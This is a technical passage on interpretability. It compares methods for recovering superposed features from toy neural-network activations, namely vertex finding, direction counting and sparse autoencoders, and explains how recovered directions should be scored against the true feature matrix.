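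If each feature is either on or off, a pair's sum is at full strength the first time the pair occurs. All five sums of neighbouring features then appear after about 1,100 inputs on average.

Greater sparsity delays this but doesn't prevent it. At p = 0.01, the average wait for one feature rises to about 100,000 inputs, and the observer collects about 960 pure samples of it in that time. Collecting more data makes vertex finding worse here, because extra pure samples don't change the hull, while the rare pairs push it outwards. In a sample of 16,000 at p = 0.05, the outermost points between two neighbouring features are typically about 1.4 from the origin. They point roughly 36 degrees away from the nearest feature, the largest angle possible in this pentagon.

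### When the features are correlated

The estimate assumes that features are independent. Two features that always occur together are both active on a fraction p of inputs instead of p², which at p = 0.05 is 20 times as often.

Correlation also affects the length of the sum. Two unit directions at an angle θ have a sum of length 2 cos(θ/2), which is 0 for an opposite pair, 1 at 120 degrees, 1.41 at a right angle and 1.73 at 60 degrees. The earlier experiments showed that toy models place correlated features at right angles where possible and side by side otherwise, and place features that exclude each other on opposite sides. The most common sums are therefore among the longest, and the sums that would cancel hardly ever occur.

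Of the two arrangements, the one with three correlated pairs causes more trouble. When two correlated pairs share the plane, with the members of each pair at right angles and only one pair active at a time, the hull is a hexagon whose corners are the four features and two spurious vertices. In sparse data, three correlated pairs form a hexagon. If only one pair is active at a time, the hull is an equilateral triangle whose corners are the three pair sums, and all six features lie on its sides, each a third of the way from the nearest corner. Vertex finding then returns three directions, each a blend of two features. It would look as if the network had merged each pair into one direction, although its weights give all six features different directions.

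Vertex finding is even harder with word data. Prieto and colleagues made each sample for their Wikipedia models by merging the words from 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. A word would almost never appear alone in these activations, so the outermost points would represent whole passages.

The spurious vertices so far have been corners of the bounded hull, and working with the cone would remove them if the feature directions lay on one side of the origin. The cone does not help when one feature never occurs without another. Suppose "labrador" is active only when "dog" is, and both are either on or off. The data then contain the direction of "dog" and the sum of the two directions, but never "labrador" alone, so the sum is an extreme ray. With continuous values the error is smaller, because some samples will have a strong "labrador" and a very weak "dog".

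Dorrell, who gives this example, proves that an optimal sparse dictionary makes the same substitution. It cannot keep one latent for "dog" and another that is active only when the first is, unless their directions coincide. Either the "dog" latent stops responding to labradors and the "labrador" latent represents the whole sum, or "dog" splits into separate breeds. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, a language model, and found none that violated the underlying condition. Pairs that violated it did appear when the same SAE ran on French text or on code, and most of them were hierarchical. Finding no nested latents in a trained SAE is therefore poor evidence that the network has no nested features.

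### Composed features in small sparse autoencoders

The penalty on an SAE's latents favours directions that reach far out, even though SAEs don't search for vertices. Demian Till argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* that this penalty could make an SAE learn common combinations of features and miss some less common features altogether. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn these six features, while a larger one might learn all nine combinations, such as "blue square", because it then needs only one active latent per input instead of two. Dorrell points out that whenever a sample uses two latents with different directions, a single latent pointing straight at the sample would incur a smaller penalty, so a wide enough dictionary has an optimum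 with one latent for each data point.

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested Till's argument on a toy model with four features and two dimensions. The features came in two sets of two, and each input had exactly one active feature from each set. The model stored the two features in each set in opposite directions, even though every feature was active on half of the inputs. They then trained SAEs on the hidden activations, with five learning rates and five penalty weights.

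In the first data set, the two active features always had the same value. At a typical setting, only one of five SAEs learned a single true feature direction, and the rest of the latents lay between the axes. In the second data set, the values were independent, and the SAEs learned the four pair sums almost every time. Some runs with a high learning rate and a low penalty found the true features, but other runs with the same settings learned the sums and reached a lower loss. In a third data set, 75 percent of the inputs had only one active feature. More SAEs found the true features, but not reliably.

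The penalty on the latents explains much of this. The next table gives the average sum of the latent values for an SAE that reconstructs every activation exactly with four latents of unit length.

| Data | Latents along the features | Latents along the pair sums |
|---|---|---|
| One from each set, equal values | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| One from each set, independent values | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| A single feature on 75 percent of inputs | 0.63 | 0.77 |

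In the first two data sets, the sums score better on the objective than the true features do. In the third, the true features score better, and by this calculation they do so whenever more than about 22 percent of the inputs have a single active feature. The SAEs that still missed them probably got stuck during training. Till suspected this too, and commented on the post that many of the SAEs did not reach the best solution for their own objective. It remains odd that the SAEs found the sums more cleanly in the second data set, since the sums' advantage is much larger in the first.

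Anders and colleagues also tried Till's proposed remedy, an extra penalty on the cosines between latents, but it did not help. The four pair sums form a cross just as the four features do, and rotating a cross does not change the cosines within it.

Another commenter objected that the SAEs had not failed, because the activations don't reveal which basis the researchers had chosen. This is right for the first data set. Adding any vector c to both directions in one set and subtracting it from both directions in the other leaves every activation unchanged, because each input has one feature from each set at equal strength. So no method could recover the original four directions from such data, and Anders conceded that the composed directions were the more natural description.

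The objection is too strong for the second data set. With independent values, the activations fill a square evenly, and the features are at the middles of its sides. Rotating the features would rotate the square. An observer who assumes that the two sets are independent can recover the axes, up to sign, with independent component analysis. One commenter offered two explanations for the SAEs' choice. The table supports the explanation that diagonal latents can be smaller in total. The other was that the principal components lie along the diagonals, but neither data set has preferred components, because the variance is the same in every direction.

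Anders and colleagues expect the effect to fade for larger sets. Two sets of k features have k² possible pairs but only 2k features, so each pair becomes rare compared with the features in it.

### Telling a sum from a feature

Pure samples of a feature are parallel, and mixtures with continuous values almost never are, so an observer can test a candidate by counting the samples along its ray. In 16,000 samples from the pentagon at p = 0.05, about 650 lie exactly on each feature direction. Only two or three lie within 1 degree of the line halfway between two neighbouring features, where the hull has its corners. Counting also finds feature directions that are not vertices of the hull.

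The contrast is weaker for on-off features, because their sums recur exactly. A feature's pure samples then outnumber the samples of a given pair by a factor of (1 − p)/p, or 19 to 1 at p = 0.05. Unequal frequencies can reverse this, since a stored feature active on 1 input in 500 has fewer pure samples than the sum of two independent features with p = 0.05. Correlation can also reverse it. In the first data set of Anders and colleagues, every activation lies on the ray of a pair sum.

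The other test is whether a candidate equals the sum of a few other candidates. In the two-feature model without superposition, this test rejects the corner (1, 1) and keeps the two features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* introduced a similar idea earlier with the meta-SAE, a second autoencoder that breaks down the decoder directions of the first into sparse sums. It might split "blue square" into "blue" and "square".

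The weights in the sum matter, especially in few dimensions. In the plane, almost any candidate is a positive combination of two others if the weights are free, so a match is evidence of a false vertex only if the weights are close to 1. This requires candidates that are near full strength. The true features must also be among the candidates. In the pentagon, the true features lie inside the hull, so the candidates are the five pair sums. No two of these add up to a third, so all five are wrongly accepted as features.

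In the triangle the true features are among the candidates, and matching still fails. The three directions add up to zero, so

(w_1 + w_2) + (w_1 + w_3) = w_1.

Each corner of the hexagon is the sum of the two corners next to it, so the test rejects the pair sums if the observer starts by accepting the three features, and rejects the features if the observer starts with the pair sums. The result is slightly better for the tetrahedron because matching removes the six pair sums from either starting point, but each feature is also the sum of three spurious vertices.

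Counting the samples near each direction usually distinguishes a triangle of features from its reverse. In 10,000 samples from a triangle at p = 0.05, about 450 lie exactly on each feature direction, and on average fewer than one lies within 1 degree of the opposite direction. With on-off features, the two counts get closer as p rises and are equal at p = 1/2. The triangle and its reverse then produce exactly the same distribution of activations, so no test on the activations can tell them apart.

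## Choosing a recovery method and running it

Vertex methods use the outermost activations, clustering methods look for directions that many activations share, and dictionary learning fits a set of directions to all the data at once. The pentagon is a good test for all three because its directions surround the origin, neighbouring features have positive dot products, and sums of features soon make the individual features hard to identify.

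### Successive projection

The successive projection algorithm repeatedly picks the longest activation and projects its direction out of the data. *Fast and Robust Recursive Algorithms for Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Vavasis, 2012) proves that it finds every direction if the directions are linearly independent, each has a pure sample, and the weights in each activation add up to at most 1. The proof relies on length being a convex function, so the longest mixture of a set of points is one of the points themselves. Projecting out that point's direction leaves a smaller problem of the same kind.

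Independent features violate the condition on the weights even without superposition. In the earlier example with two perpendicular features, p = 0.1 and 1,000 inputs, about two of the ten mixtures are longer than 1, so the algorithm probably starts with a mixture. If the data pass the half-space test, rescaling them onto a slice fixes this, and the algorithm picks one feature, then the other, and stops.

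The successive projection algorithm is also fast, taking about 6mNr arithmetic operations to make r picks from N activations in m dimensions. For 30 picks from 100,000 activations in 30 dimensions, that is 540 million operations, or about a second on a laptop. Barbarino and Gillis (2024) note in *On the Robustness of the Successive Projection Algorithm* that it selects the same columns as QR factorisation with column pivoting, a routine in most numerical software.

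Suppose the data are pure samples from a pentagon, including one of each feature at full strength, and the algorithm picks w_1 first. Projecting out w_1 leaves its two neighbours with length sin 72° = 0.951 and the other two features with length 0.588. The algorithm then picks a neighbour, and the second projection leaves nothing, so it finds only two of the five features.

Each pick uses up one dimension, so the algorithm can return at most m directions. With 30 perpendicular antipodal pairs and pure samples, it returns one member of each pair, or 30 of the 60 features. The observer can find the other 30 by reversing each vector and looking for activations in that direction, which amounts to splitting each component at zero.

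The result is worse on the full data. Among 16,000 inputs from the pentagon at p = 0.05, the longest activation is a sum of features with a length of about 1.5, roughly halfway between two neighbouring features. The second pick is usually also a sum, so the algorithm returns two directions, neither of which is a feature.

### Finding more than m directions

Appending the same constant to every activation adds a dimension and allows one more pick. Replacing the first projection with a translation that moves the first point found to the origin also allows one more pick. Barbarino and Gillis trace this second approach to work on topic models. Both versions require the weights to add up to exactly 1. Pure samples meet this condition when the directions surround the origin, because the origin is then a weighted average of the directions, and any missing weight can be spread over them in the same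 proportions without changing the activation.

A limit of m + 1 vertices lets vertex finding recover every feature in one triangle or one tetrahedron, but only three of the five in a pentagon and 31 of the 60 in 30 antipodal pairs. Those 31 are both members of one pair and one member of each of the other 29.

A few mixtures can cause errors even with the triangle. After the translation, the other two features are each 1.73 from the first, but their sum at full strength is 2 from it. In 10,000 inputs at p = 0.05, four or five mixtures of these two features lie farther from the first than either feature does alone. The algorithm therefore picks a spurious vertex near −w_1 as its second direction.

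Gillis's successive nonnegative projection algorithm (SNPA) has no such limit on the number of directions. From each activation, it subtracts the nearest point in the convex hull of the origin and the vectors chosen so far, rather than everything along a chosen vector. It then picks the activation with the longest residual. A feature on the far side of the origin from w_1 keeps its full length because the nearest point in the hull is the origin.

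The next table shows the picks on pure samples from the pentagon, with w_1 to w_5 in order around the circle. In the translated version, the length of the second pick is its distance from w_1. Ties can change which features a method picks, but not how many it picks.

| Method | Picks, with the length at each step | Features found |
|---|---|---|
| Successive projection | w_1 (1), w_2 (0.95) | 2 |
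| Translated successive projection | w_1 (1), w_3 (1.90), w_4 (1.12) | 3 |
| SNPA with a cone in place of the hull | w_1 (1), w_3 (1), w_4 (0.95) | 3 |
| SNPA | w_1 (1), w_3 (1), w_4 (0.95), w_2 (0.69), w_5 (0.69) | 5 |

In the cone version, the residual is the distance to the cone of the vectors chosen so far. Once the search has chosen w_1 and w_3, their cone contains w_2, so w_2's residual is zero. Adding w_4 makes the cone the whole plane and ends the search. XRAY, an established method, also projects onto cones but picks points by a different rule. According to Gillis, XRAY can miss a direction even without noise if two directions tie under that rule.

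SNPA does especially well when no two features have a positive dot product. Every point in the hull of the origin and the other features then has a zero or negative dot product with any feature SNPA has not yet picked, so none of these points is closer to that feature than the origin is. Each unit-length feature therefore keeps a residual of 1 until SNPA picks it, and SNPA recovers all 60 features from pure samples of 30 antipodal pairs.

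Noise can still cause trouble if two features have the same residual. Gillis gives the example of a triangle with corners (4, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 1). After the first pick, the other two corners both have the residual (0, 1), as does every point on the line between them, so any of these points could be picked next. This does not happen in the regular triangle or pentagon, where the remaining features always have different residuals.

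On the full triangle data, SNPA finds the features even though the weights often add up to more than 1. The sum of two features is never longer than 1, and in 10,000 inputs at p = 0.05 the longest pure samples are longer than nearly every mixture. SNPA therefore picks the three features first, with residuals close to 1. The next residual is about 0.43 and comes from a sum, so the observer can use the drop to decide where to stop. In the pentagon and in two perpendicular pairs, the sums are longer than the features, so SNPA picks sums first.

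### Linear programming and archetypes

Another approach is to test whether each activation is a mixture of the others. Each test is a linear program, and the activations that are not mixtures are the vertices. Gillis and Vavasis review several methods of this type, which do not need linearly independent directions. Their drawback is the amount of computation, since one version solves a program for every activation and another solves a single problem with N² variables for N activations. The 16,000 pentagon inputs produce about 3,600 non-empty activations, so the single problem would have about 13 million variables.

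These methods succeed on pure samples whenever each feature lies outside the hull of the origin and the other features. The distance from a feature to that hull, which Gillis calls α, is a rough guide to how much noise a method can tolerate. For unit directions, α is 1 in pairs, triangles and tetrahedra, 0.73 in the square antiprism and 0.69 in the pentagon, so vertex finding works on pure samples from these small shapes. Mixtures make recovery difficult because most of the exact vertices are then sums of features.

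Archetypal analysis looks for a fixed number of points, called archetypes, that are weighted averages of data points and whose own weighted averages fit the data as closely as possible. It suits noisy data better than an exact search because an archetype can average several activations. But on the pentagon data, the five best-fitting archetypes lie near the outermost sums, about 1.4 from the origin. They form a pentagon whose sides are 1.13 from the origin, so it contains all the features and most of their mixtures. Archetypes at the true features would leave many mixtures outside.

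### Looking for vertices inside the hull

Sometimes a feature lies inside the hull of other features, even among pure samples. For example, if three-dimensional data lie on one side of the origin, the flat slice through them could be a triangle with three features at its corners and a fourth inside. SNPA finds the corners but cannot distinguish the inner feature from a mixture of the three at the corners.

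Nadisic, Vandaele and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, find such features by assuming that each data point mixes at most k of them. With k = 2, the three corner features can explain only the points on the sides of the triangle. The inner feature and its mixtures with each corner remain unexplained. Their algorithm, BRASSENS, has three steps:

1. Run SNPA to find the outer vertices.
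2. Repeatedly add the data point farthest from everything that k chosen points can explain, until no point is left unexplained.
3. Discard any point added in the second step that is itself a combination of k other chosen points.

The second step often picks a mixture before the inner feature, because the mixture can be farther from the sides. Once the algorithm has also picked the inner feature, the third step removes the mixture.

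BRASSENS provably finds all the directions if k is smaller than the number of dimensions the data span, no feature is a non-negative combination of k others, and the mixing weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. The problem is NP-complete in general for any fixed k of 2 or more, but under these conditions it takes polynomial time for fixed k. The running time still grows quickly, from 0.26 seconds for 25 points in three dimensions with k = 2 to 396 seconds for 40 points in six dimensions with k = 5.

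Nadisic and colleagues tested SNPA and BRASSENS on a satellite image of a city, keeping only three of its 162 wavelength bands and assuming at most two materials per pixel. Both methods returned five materials, but one of SNPA's blended dirt, road and roof tops, while BRASSENS isolated the road. BRASSENS took 33 seconds, compared with 3.8 seconds for SNPA.

The pentagon fails these conditions because in two dimensions k has to be 1, and each feature is a positive combination of its two neighbours. The square antiprism meets the conditions for k = 2, since no three of its directions lie in a plane. But BRASSENS cannot run on it unchanged, because the first step assumes weights that add up to at most 1, and data that surround the origin cannot be rescaled onto a slice to meet this assumption. SNPA would pick sums of features in the first step, and the third step does not check those picks.

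An observer can apply the idea of the third step to directions instead. A sample with two active features is a positive combination of two other samples of the same features, one on each side of it. A pure sample, which has one active feature, is almost never a positive combination of two non-parallel samples. Discarding every sample that is such a combination would therefore leave only the feature directions, provided that no sample has three active features.

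At p = 0.05, about 90 of 16,000 antiprism inputs have three or more active features, and the test would wrongly accept nearly all of them. It would also have to check more than 14 million pairs for each of about 5,400 samples. The approach is therefore best for small data sets in which each feature has at least one pure sample, but too few for counting to work.

### Counting and clustering directions

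If a recording has more speakers than microphones, no linear filter can separate all the voices. But in a short time window and a narrow band of frequencies, often only one person is speaking. The relative loudness at the microphones then depends only on that speaker's position, so all the moments when that person speaks alone lie along one line through the origin. Bofill and Zibulevsky used this sparsity for audio separation in 2001. The method is to look for moments with a single source, cluster their directions, and treat each cluster as one speaker.

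For the toy model, one change is necessary. Sound waves take both signs, so audio methods treat w and −w as the same direction. Feature values are never negative, and ignoring the sign would merge the two members of every antipodal pair. With signs kept, the procedure is:

1. Remove the empty inputs and any very short activations.
2. Divide each remaining activation by its length.
3. For each one, count how many others point in almost exactly the same direction.
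4. Keep the directions with counts well above the background, and merge those that nearly coincide.
5. Take the longest activation along each direction as an estimate of the feature at full strength.

The first step matters because dropped features and noise give an empty input a random direction, and scaling it to unit length makes that direction look as significant as any other.

At p = 0.05, 16,000 pentagon inputs contain about 3,260 pure samples and 360 mixtures. In the earlier count for these data, about 650 samples lay on each feature direction and almost none lay halfway between two features. With bins one degree wide, a threshold of ten samples per bin therefore returns exactly five directions. The longest pure sample of each feature has an expected value above 0.998, so the recovered lengths are also nearly right. The same threshold would detect a feature active on only one input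 in 500, which would have about 26 pure samples.

Counting succeeds where SNPA fails on the same data because the rare mixtures enlarge the hull but hardly change the counts. However, counting requires several pure samples of each feature, whereas a vertex method requires only one.

On-off features need a higher threshold because their sums recur exactly. About 34 inputs fall on the sum of each neighbouring pair, so a threshold of ten returns ten directions, five of which are sums. A threshold of 100 removes the sums, but it also removes any rare features.

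Features can be recovered even when most samples are mixtures. In a model with 30 antipodal pairs at p = 0.05, only 15 percent of the non-empty activations are pure, but 16,000 inputs still give about 39 parallel samples of each feature, while mixtures almost never point in the same direction in 30 dimensions. Binning directions is impractical in that many dimensions, but comparing all pairs of non-empty activations takes only about 116 million dot products.

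Noise spreads each cluster. If the sideways error is 0.05, keeping only activations longer than 0.5 limits the error in direction to about 6 degrees for pure samples, but discards about half of them. Six degrees is small compared with the 72 degrees between neighbours in a pentagon. The same error would matter more in the diffuse arrangement of 160 features in 20 dimensions, where 16,000 inputs at p = 0.05 contain fewer than one pure sample per feature.

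K-means clustering assigns every activation to one of K clusters without searching for pure samples. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) describes it as a factorisation in which each sample uses exactly one direction. This is nearly true for the pentagon, and clustering by angle with K = 5 works if the initial centres are well spread out. In the model with 30 pairs, most activations in each cluster would be mixtures.

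In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) tried K-means by angle on a 256-neuron layer of an image network. They scored each direction by using another network to measure the similarity of the five images that activated it most. K-means scored higher than PCA, ICA, NMF and a sparse autoencoder, with an average of −0.0159 against −0.0188 for the best autoencoder, in arbitrary units. This is evidence that the clusters are easy to interpret, but it does not show that they match the network's features. The score hardly changed between 128 and 512 clusters, so it does not indicate how many features there are either.

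### Dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders

Dictionary learning does not require any activation to be pure or extreme. It minimises the loss described earlier, the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the latents. Here the penalty has weight 2λ and the directions have length 1. A simple method alternates between finding the best latents for the current directions and the best directions for the current latents. A sparse autoencoder replaces the first step with an encoder that computes the latents in one pass, which makes large data sets practical.

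On the pentagon data, a dictionary with five directions should find the features if training goes well. With a small λ the reconstruction is nearly perfect, so the dictionary with the smaller latent sum has the lower loss. A pure sample has an average latent sum of 0.50 if the directions match the features and 0.62 if they lie along the five sums of neighbours. Directions along the sums give a slightly smaller latent sum on mixtures of neighbours, 0.95 against 1.00, but fewer than 5 percent of the non-empty samples are such mixtures.

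The observer does not know that the right number of latents is five, and larger dictionaries learn latents beyond the features. Dorrell derives a test for whether an extra latent could lower the loss. If every activation's reconstruction error is at most λ, a locally optimal dictionary is also globally optimal, and adding latents does not lower the loss.

The true pentagon dictionary fails this test. The penalty makes every latent slightly too small, which leaves an error with a dot product of λ with each active direction. For a pure sample, the error has length λ. When two neighbouring features are strongly active, the error lies halfway between them and has length λ/cos 36° = 1.24λ, so a sixth latent in that direction would reduce the loss. Adding the directions halfway between all five pairs of neighbours to the dictionary lowers the average latent sum for mixtures of neighbours from 1.00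 to 0.87.

The same calculation gives 1.41λ for two perpendicular features and 2λ for two features of a triangle. The gain from adding a latent for the sum of two features may be too small for training to find, but an SAE with many spare latents can return both the features and some of their sums. Training SAEs of several sizes is therefore better than choosing one large size at the start.

Dictionary learning is still the best choice when most activations are mixtures and the features are not in perpendicular pairs. It worked without any pure samples in the earlier synthetic tests, where neither counting nor vertex finding could have succeeded.

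People used sparse coding to interpret learned representations before they used SAEs. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work, much of it on word vectors. In a 2015 study, people picked out the word that did not belong in a group. They were right 57 percent of the time when the groups were based on the original coordinates and 71 percent when they were based on sparse codes. In a 2012 study, precision on a similar task was 46 percent with singular value decomposition and 92 percent with a non-negative sparse method. Like the image scores above, these results measure whether directions make sense to people, since nobody knows the true features of word vectors.

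An observer who can run part of the network can also use a Fourier transform. If a known function of h is a sum of responses to individual directions, its Fourier transform is concentrated on lines through the origin along those directions. The sum of the toy model's outputs is such a function. Liu finds the lines by measuring how much of the transform lies in different regions and searching the promising ones more finely. The method needs no pure samples, and for a pentagon it would find five lines.

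### Hull-based methods on real activations

Researchers have adapted two of these ideas to large models, although neither adaptation searches for vertices. Ordinary SAEs can learn quite different dictionaries after small changes to the data. To reduce this instability, *Archetypal SAE* (2025) requires every dictionary direction to be a mixture of activations, as in archetypal analysis. The rest of the SAE stays the same, so the constraint works with TopK, JumpReLU and other types. In a comparison on four vision models, five older methods were more stable than ordinary SAEs but reconstructed the data less well. The archetypal version was also more stable than ordinary SAEs.

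For the shapes in toy models, requiring the dictionary vectors to lie in the hull of the activations would not narrow down their directions. If the activations surround the origin, their hull contains a short vector in every direction, so the constraint limits only the lengths of the dictionary vectors. It rules out directions only if the activations lie on one side of the origin or do not span the whole space. Greater stability also does not imply correct features, since a method can return the same sums of features every time.

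*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) applies semi-NMF to the hidden neurons in language models' MLP layers. Each direction is a group of neurons that act together, and the latents give each group's strength on each input. This factorization has the same form as the toy model's equation h = Wx, with non-negative feature values x and signed weights W.

A good fit is not enough to identify the features, however. The earlier construction with m + 1 directions showed that three directions with non-negative latents can reproduce the pentagon data exactly. With five directions and no other constraint, many different sets fit perfectly. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* adds a penalty on the sum of the latents, on the assumption that each input contains only a few concepts. This penalty makes the method a form of dictionary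 learning, with the same tendency to favour sums of features.

### Matching the method to the data

The half-space test and a count of parallel activations both take little compute, so it makes sense to run them first. Together they show whether the data have a usable cone and enough pure samples. The next table assumes noise-free activations with the empty input at zero.

| Arrangement | Sparsity and co-occurrence | Method | Expected failure |
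|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature has its own dimension | Each feature sometimes active alone | Rescale onto a slice, then successive projection | A feature that never occurs without another comes out as their sum |
| One triangle | Sparse, independent | SNPA, stopping when the residual drops, or counting directions | Continuing past the drop adds sums |
| One tetrahedron | At most one feature active | Successive projection with an added constant, or SNPA | A few mixtures are enough to replace features with sums |
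| Antipodal pairs | Enough pure samples | Counting directions with signs | One signed variable looks like two features |
| Antipodal pairs | Mostly mixtures, pairs independent of each other | ICA, then splitting at zero | Correlation between pairs tilts the axes |
| Pentagon or antiprism | Sparse, continuous values | Counting directions | Misses features with few pure samples |
| Pentagon or antiprism | Sparse, on-off values | Counting directions with a higher threshold | Rare features and common sums have similar counts |
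| Tetrahedron or antiprism | At most two features active, few pure samples | Testing samples against pairs of others | Accepts samples with three active features |
| Many features with small overlaps | A few active at a time, no pure samples | Dictionary learning or SAEs in several sizes | Adds latents for common sums and misses rare features |
| Any | Features always active together at equal strength | None that uses only activations | Returns their sum as one feature |

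## Checking whether a recovered direction is a real feature

How well recovered directions appear to match the columns of W depends heavily on the matching rules, and loose rules can make a half-failed recovery look perfect.

### Scoring against a known W

The following checks work for any method that returns a list of candidate directions:

1. Remove the columns of W that belong to dropped features, since the activations contain almost nothing of them.
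2. Compute the cosine between every candidate and every remaining column, and keep its sign.
3. Match candidates to columns one to one so that the total cosine is as high as possible, and reject any match below a chosen bar. The Hungarian algorithm, available in standard software, finds the best matching.
4. Count the missed features (columns without a match) and the false directions (candidates without a match) separately.
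5. Repeat the recovery with new random seeds and with samples of several sizes.
6. Score the same number of random directions in the same way.

An antipodal pair, w and −w, shows why steps 2 and 3 are both necessary. The next table shows how many features a method gets credit for under different rules.

| Candidates returned | Unsigned cosine, best candidate for each feature | Unsigned cosine, one to one | Signed cosine, one to one |
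|---|---|---|---|
| w | 2 | 1 | 1, with 1 missed |
| w and a near copy of w | 2 | 2 | 1, with 1 missed and 1 false |
| w and −w | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With an unsigned cosine, a single candidate gets credit for both features in an antipodal pair. Adding one-to-one matching while keeping the unsigned cosine fixes this only if the method returns no duplicates. The error is largest in models that contain only antipodal pairs. Given pure samples from 30 such pairs, successive projection finds 30 of the 60 features, but unsigned cosine without one-to-one matching would score it 60 out of 60.

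The result also depends on the cosine similarity required for a match. In a pentagon, the sum of two neighbouring features is 36 degrees from each of them, a cosine of 0.81, so a threshold of 0.8 would count the five sums of neighbouring pairs as a perfect recovery. A threshold of 0.9 rejects these sums but still allows errors of up to 26 degrees, and five random directions in the plane would match 2.7 of the five features on average. With a threshold of 0.99, five random directions would match about one.

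Cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, so a cosine check would pass the pentagon's sums of three neighbours even though they are too long. Candidates meant to show a feature at full strength need a separate length check.

Comparing samples of several sizes helps diagnose spurious vertices. On the pentagon, a vertex method's score falls as the sample grows, while a counting method's score should rise.

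Published recovery rates are not comparable when they are scored differently. Shi and colleagues point out that some benchmarks match directions one to one and report the average cosine, while others count the features whose best match has a cosine above 0.8.

### Good reconstruction with poor recovery

Bal compared two kinds of SAE on the toy model with 32 features, 8 dimensions and S = 0.95, which stored 22 features. An L1 SAE has the usual penalty on the sum of its latents, while a TopK SAE has no penalty but keeps only the k largest latents on each input. Every SAE had 128 latents. A stored feature counted as recovered if any decoder direction had an unsigned cosine of at least 0.90 with it. The results are averages over three seeds.

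| SAE | Latents active per input | Reconstruction loss | Share of the 22 features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, weakest penalty | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 0.15 |
| L1 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 0.23 |
| L1 | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 0.27 |
| L1, strongest penalty | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 0.77 |
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 0.11 |
| TopK, k = 9 | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 0.23 |
| TopK, k = 6 | 6.0 | 0.0017 | 0.53 |
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 1.00 |

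With about four active latents, TopK recovered every stored feature and L1 recovered about three quarters of them. But across the table, SAEs with better reconstruction had worse recovery. The TopK SAE with k = 13 had a loss about 34 times lower than the one with k = 4, but recovered only 11 percent of the features. This is expected because an average input has only 1.1 active stored features, and an SAE that can use 13 latents at once in 8 dimensions can rebuild almost any activation without having latents along the features.

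That result is about what random directions would give, a comparison Bal did not make. In 8 dimensions, a random direction has an unsigned cosine of at least 0.90 with a given feature about once in 1,060 tries. With 128 random directions, about 11 percent of the features would have a match by chance, the same share as for the SAE with k = 13. Using signed cosines would reduce this to about 6 percent. With a threshold of 0.8 and unsigned cosines, random directions would match 71 percent of the features.

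Bal calls the share in the last column "recovery precision", but it measures how many of the features the SAE found and does not count false directions. Even if the SAE recovers 22 features perfectly, at least 106 of its 128 latents have no feature of their own. An observer without W would not know which latents to discard.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap on a larger scale. They generated activations from 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and sparsity. When all features were equally frequent, three of the four SAE types explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost no features. One of these, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200 at a threshold of 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9 percent of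 the features.

When feature frequencies varied widely, as they probably do in real networks, TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three methods recovered 7 to 9 percent, although all four explained about 71 percent of the variance. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. A threshold of 0.8 is safe here because a random direction in 100 dimensions almost never comes that close to a given feature.

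### Latents that match a feature but never respond to it

A decoder direction can match a feature even if its latent stays at zero whenever the feature is present, because the encoder has its own weights. Bal tested for this by presenting each of the 22 stored features alone on 500 inputs and recording whether its best-matching latent was ever active. If the latent was never active, Bal calls the match causally inert.

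In the well-trained SAE (k = 4), 2 of the 22 matches were inert. In the degraded one (k = 13), 17 of the 22 (77 percent) were inert. The abstract says these 17 features had passed the 0.90 bar, and Shi and colleagues repeat this, but it cannot be right because this type of SAE recovered only 11 percent of the features. Bal names only one of the 17 as above the bar, with a cosine of 0.92. Many of the others were probably poor matches, so it is not surprising that they were inert.

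Bal later repeated the audit with a fully deterministic version of the code:

| | k = 4 | k = 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Features above the bar, of 22 | 22 | 18 |
| Of these, inert | 2 | 3 |
| Cosines of the inert matches | 0.9997, 0.9998 | 0.986, 0.994, 0.9995 |

These inert matches all have excellent cosines, which makes them better evidence than the original 17. But the recovery rate for k = 13 rose from 11 percent to 82 percent between the two versions. Bal attributes the changed counts to training that converged to different weights, but the three original seeds differed by only about 6 percentage points, so it seems more likely that something else in the set-up also changed. The repeat audit used a single seed for each SAE.

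### How opposite pairs produce inert matches

All five inert matches in the second audit came from antipodal pairs. In the SAE with k = 4, for example, the directions of features 1 and 8 had a cosine of −0.9998, and latent 78 was the best unsigned match for both. It pointed along feature 1 and was active on every input with feature 1. An input with feature 8 makes the latent's pre-activation negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero.

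This is the case in the first row of the antipodal table, where one direction is counted as two. Signed cosines alone would have rejected latent 78 as a match for feature 8. Bal's code records the sign of each match but leaves it out of the recovery score. The code also deliberately lets several features share a latent, because a shared latent is a useful warning sign. That is a good reason to inspect the unsigned matches, but not to base the score on them.

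The reported losses are evidence against Bal's conclusion that the SAE learns one latent for each shared line and that better training therefore cannot remove this kind of inert match. Failing entirely to reconstruct a feature with a unit-length column would add about 0.05 × 1/3 ≈ 0.017 to the loss, or 0.033 for two such features. The total loss for k = 4 was only 0.011. If this is the summed squared error that Bal's training code minimises, other latents must have been reconstructing most of the two supposedly inert features. One of them may well point along feature 8, with a slightly lower unsigned cosine than latent 78, but Bal does not report the best match with a positive sign. Dorrell's result for data on a line also predicts two opposite latents for such a pair.

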